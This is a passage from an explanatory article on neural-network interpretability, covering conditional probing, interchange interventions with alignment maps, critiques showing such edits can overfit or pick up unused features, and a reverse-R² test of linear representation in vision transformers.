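Usable information can rise from one layer to the next, because a layer can put information into a form that probes in V can read. In BlueDot's network, the accuracies of the linear probes for country correspond to about 0.92 bits before layer L, 0.01 bits at layer L and 0.76 bits after it, assuming their errors were equally common in both directions. The neural-network probe on two learned coordinates got about 0.82 bits at layer L.

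Hewitt and colleagues extended the measure in 2021 with conditional probing, which asks how much the activations add to a baseline B that the probe already has, such as the input embedding:

I_V(h → s | B) = H_V(s | B) − H_V(s | B, h)

The gate is the natural baseline for a gated code. The table gives the usable information about s, in bits, when s and g are balanced and independent.

| What the probe receives | h = s·g·v + g·u, linear | h = s·g·v + g·u, degree 2 | h = s·g·v, linear | h = s·g·v, degree 2 |
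| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h, with g as an extra input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h, with a separate probe for each value of g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving a linear probe the gate g as an extra input doesn't help, because the probe still can't multiply g by the activations h. Within-context probes recover the whole bit because separate weights for each gate value are equivalent to a single probe that can multiply every activation by g. A successful within-context probe is therefore a non-linear readout of h and g together, even though it is linear in h for each value of g.

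Conditional probing also helps with the ingredients problem. Suppose the network stores A and B along separate directions, and the target is A·B. A degree-2 probe gets one bit from h, but it could get the same bit from A and B alone, so h adds nothing when A and B are the baseline. Now suppose the network has also computed A·B and stored it along its own direction. A linear probe with A and B as its baseline then gains one bit from h, since it can't form the product itself. The restriction to linear probes is useful here because it isolates what the network computed.

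The definition leaves open which family to choose. One reasonable choice is the set of functions the next layer can compute, but that again includes the XOR of any two stored features. The network may also not use information that the next layer could extract.

### Editing a non-linear coordinate

Testing whether the network uses a feature requires editing its activations. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then copies the value of one variable from the source run into the base run and lets the rest of the network run. If the network uses the variable as a hypothesised algorithm does, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

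With a non-linear code, the researcher has to separate the variables before swapping one. In the magnitude code with food as the gate, food sets the sign of the projection and country sets its size (1 if a country is mentioned, 3 if not). A base text that mentions a food but no country lies at +3, and a source text that mentions a country but no food lies at −1. To transfer only the country, the researcher keeps the base's sign and takes the source's size, which gives +1. Copying the whole projection would give −1 and change food as well.

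The function that splits the projection into sign and size is an alignment map. It must be invertible so that the researcher can convert the values back to ordinary activations after the swap. The edits to distance in BlueDot's network used the same approach, and the country output usually changed as predicted while the other outputs rarely changed. Such evidence is scarce for larger systems. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable.

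### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues object that such a test means nothing if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, under these assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
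- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The map can act roughly as a lookup table. Because each input produces unique activations, the map can identify the inputs involved in a swap and map them to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

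The paper's experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used Pythia models and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm tested has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task, so the theorem's last assumption is evidently not needed in practice. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

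One answer is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this where there is reason to believe the feature is stored linearly, and they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity without that assumption. For a gated code, however, the assumption would rule out non-linear storage from the start, when whether the feature is stored that way is the question.

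Other restrictions can still rule out much of the overfitting. A map should work on new material, since the researchers' maps had low accuracy on names absent from training. It should also do much better on the trained network than on an untrained copy.

A third safeguard is to fix the map without using the outputs of edited runs. The maps in these experiments were trained on those outputs. In BlueDot's network, the solver who found the bullseye took the plane from a probe trained on country labels, and only then moved texts towards or away from the centre. That map could not have been fitted to produce the desired answers under editing, so its success is much harder to dismiss.

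### Edits that work on an unused variable

Even a simple map can pass the test with a variable that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit that takes two pairs of objects and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. One variable, d₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, d₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in one step. The circuit never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but if +1 means "yes" and −1 means "no", the product d₁·d₂ is +1 when the second pair matches and −1 when it doesn't.

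This is a gated code, with d₁ as the gate. To flip the product while keeping d₁ fixed, a researcher has to flip d₂, which flips the answer. The edit therefore has the same effect as it would in a circuit that first compares the second pair and then uses the result. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under edits does not establish where in the network a variable is represented.

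Disc colour in Othello-GPT fits this pattern. Changing a disc's colour while the player to move stays the same also changes whether the disc is "mine", and the network uses this ownership feature. *Emergent World Representations* found that edits made through non-linear colour probes changed the network's predictions, but edits to ownership would explain the result equally well.

Editing the gate alone can distinguish the two explanations. In the two-axis gated code, a researcher could flip the projection onto u, which carries g, and leave the projection onto v, which carries s·g, unchanged. If later layers multiply the projections, this edit changes the target's value, so the output should change too. If they use only s·g, the output should stay the same. This test works only if the network doesn't also use the gate for something else that affects the same output.

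The problem remains even if the test allows only linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and no other part of the model uses it. Suppose another direction controls whether the next verb is singular (−0.5) or plural (+0.5).

| State | Gender neuron | Number direction | Next verb |
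| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after a swap along the diagonal | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ by 2 on the gender neuron and by 0 along the number direction, so swapping their positions along the diagonal between these two axes adds 1 on each axis. The model then produces a plural verb, as if the subject's gender determined it. Distributed Alignment Search, the method one team used on BlueDot's network, finds such spurious features with linear maps in real tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, according to the paper.

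A useful check is to remove the variable and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Deleting the gender neuron would leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, but removing the bullseye coordinates left BlueDot's network at chance on country. The evidence supports saying that BlueDot's network represents country, although a linear probe at layer L misses it. For disc colour, the better description is that Othello-GPT represents ownership and the probe computes the colour.

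### A good linear probe doesn't prove linear storage

Success with a linear probe can mislead too. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) that a sufficiently wide network with random weights makes almost any smooth property linearly readable. In their simulation, two numbers pass through a random network, and a linear probe needs only about 100 activations to recover both almost perfectly, although most of the variation in the activations is not a linear function of either number.

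They therefore also run the prediction in reverse, using a linear regression to predict the activations from the known factors. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that this regression explains. Suppose 12 factors each occupy one activation with variance 1, and 108 other activations, also with variance 1, are uncorrelated with them. A linear probe recovers the factors perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 12/120 = 0.1.

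A network that stores many other things can't score highly on this measure, so Kutluozen and colleagues compare the score with a ceiling. For r independent factors, the ceiling is the share of variance explained by the top r principal components. In the example the ceiling is also 0.1, so the factors take up as much variance as they could.

The experiment tested six pretrained vision transformers on computer-generated scenes with four people and two animals. The factors were the 12 position coordinates. The results are averaged over two visual styles, with 10,000 images each.

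| Model | Linear probe R² | Reverse R² | Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling | Reverse R², untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.38 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.26 | 0.024 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 | 0.224 | 0.35 | 0.028 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 | 0.186 | 0.27 | 0.020 |
| CLIP-B | 0.87 | 0.174 | 0.27 | 0.020 |

Training clearly increases the share of variance that positions explain, but even the highest score is well under half of its ceiling. In the paper's two other tests, the models also fall between a random network and one organised around the factors. The first test checks whether the leading principal components are linear functions of the factors. The second trains a probe on one of the two visual styles and tests it on the other style. For DINOv3-B, using activations averaged over the image, the correlation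 between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles.

These results don't show that the models store position non-linearly. The paper's definition of a linear representation requires the factors to account for most of the variance, which is much stricter than requiring each factor to have a direction. A network could store a feature along a single low-variance direction and rely on it heavily, but the feature would still have a low reverse R², even relative to the ceiling. The measure also depends on the images. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, an untrained DINOv3-B had a reverse R² of 0.61, while the trained model had 0.09.

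The reverse test, like a linear probe, misses a feature behind a balanced gate. The feature has zero covariance with every activation, so its reverse R² is zero however much the network relies on it.
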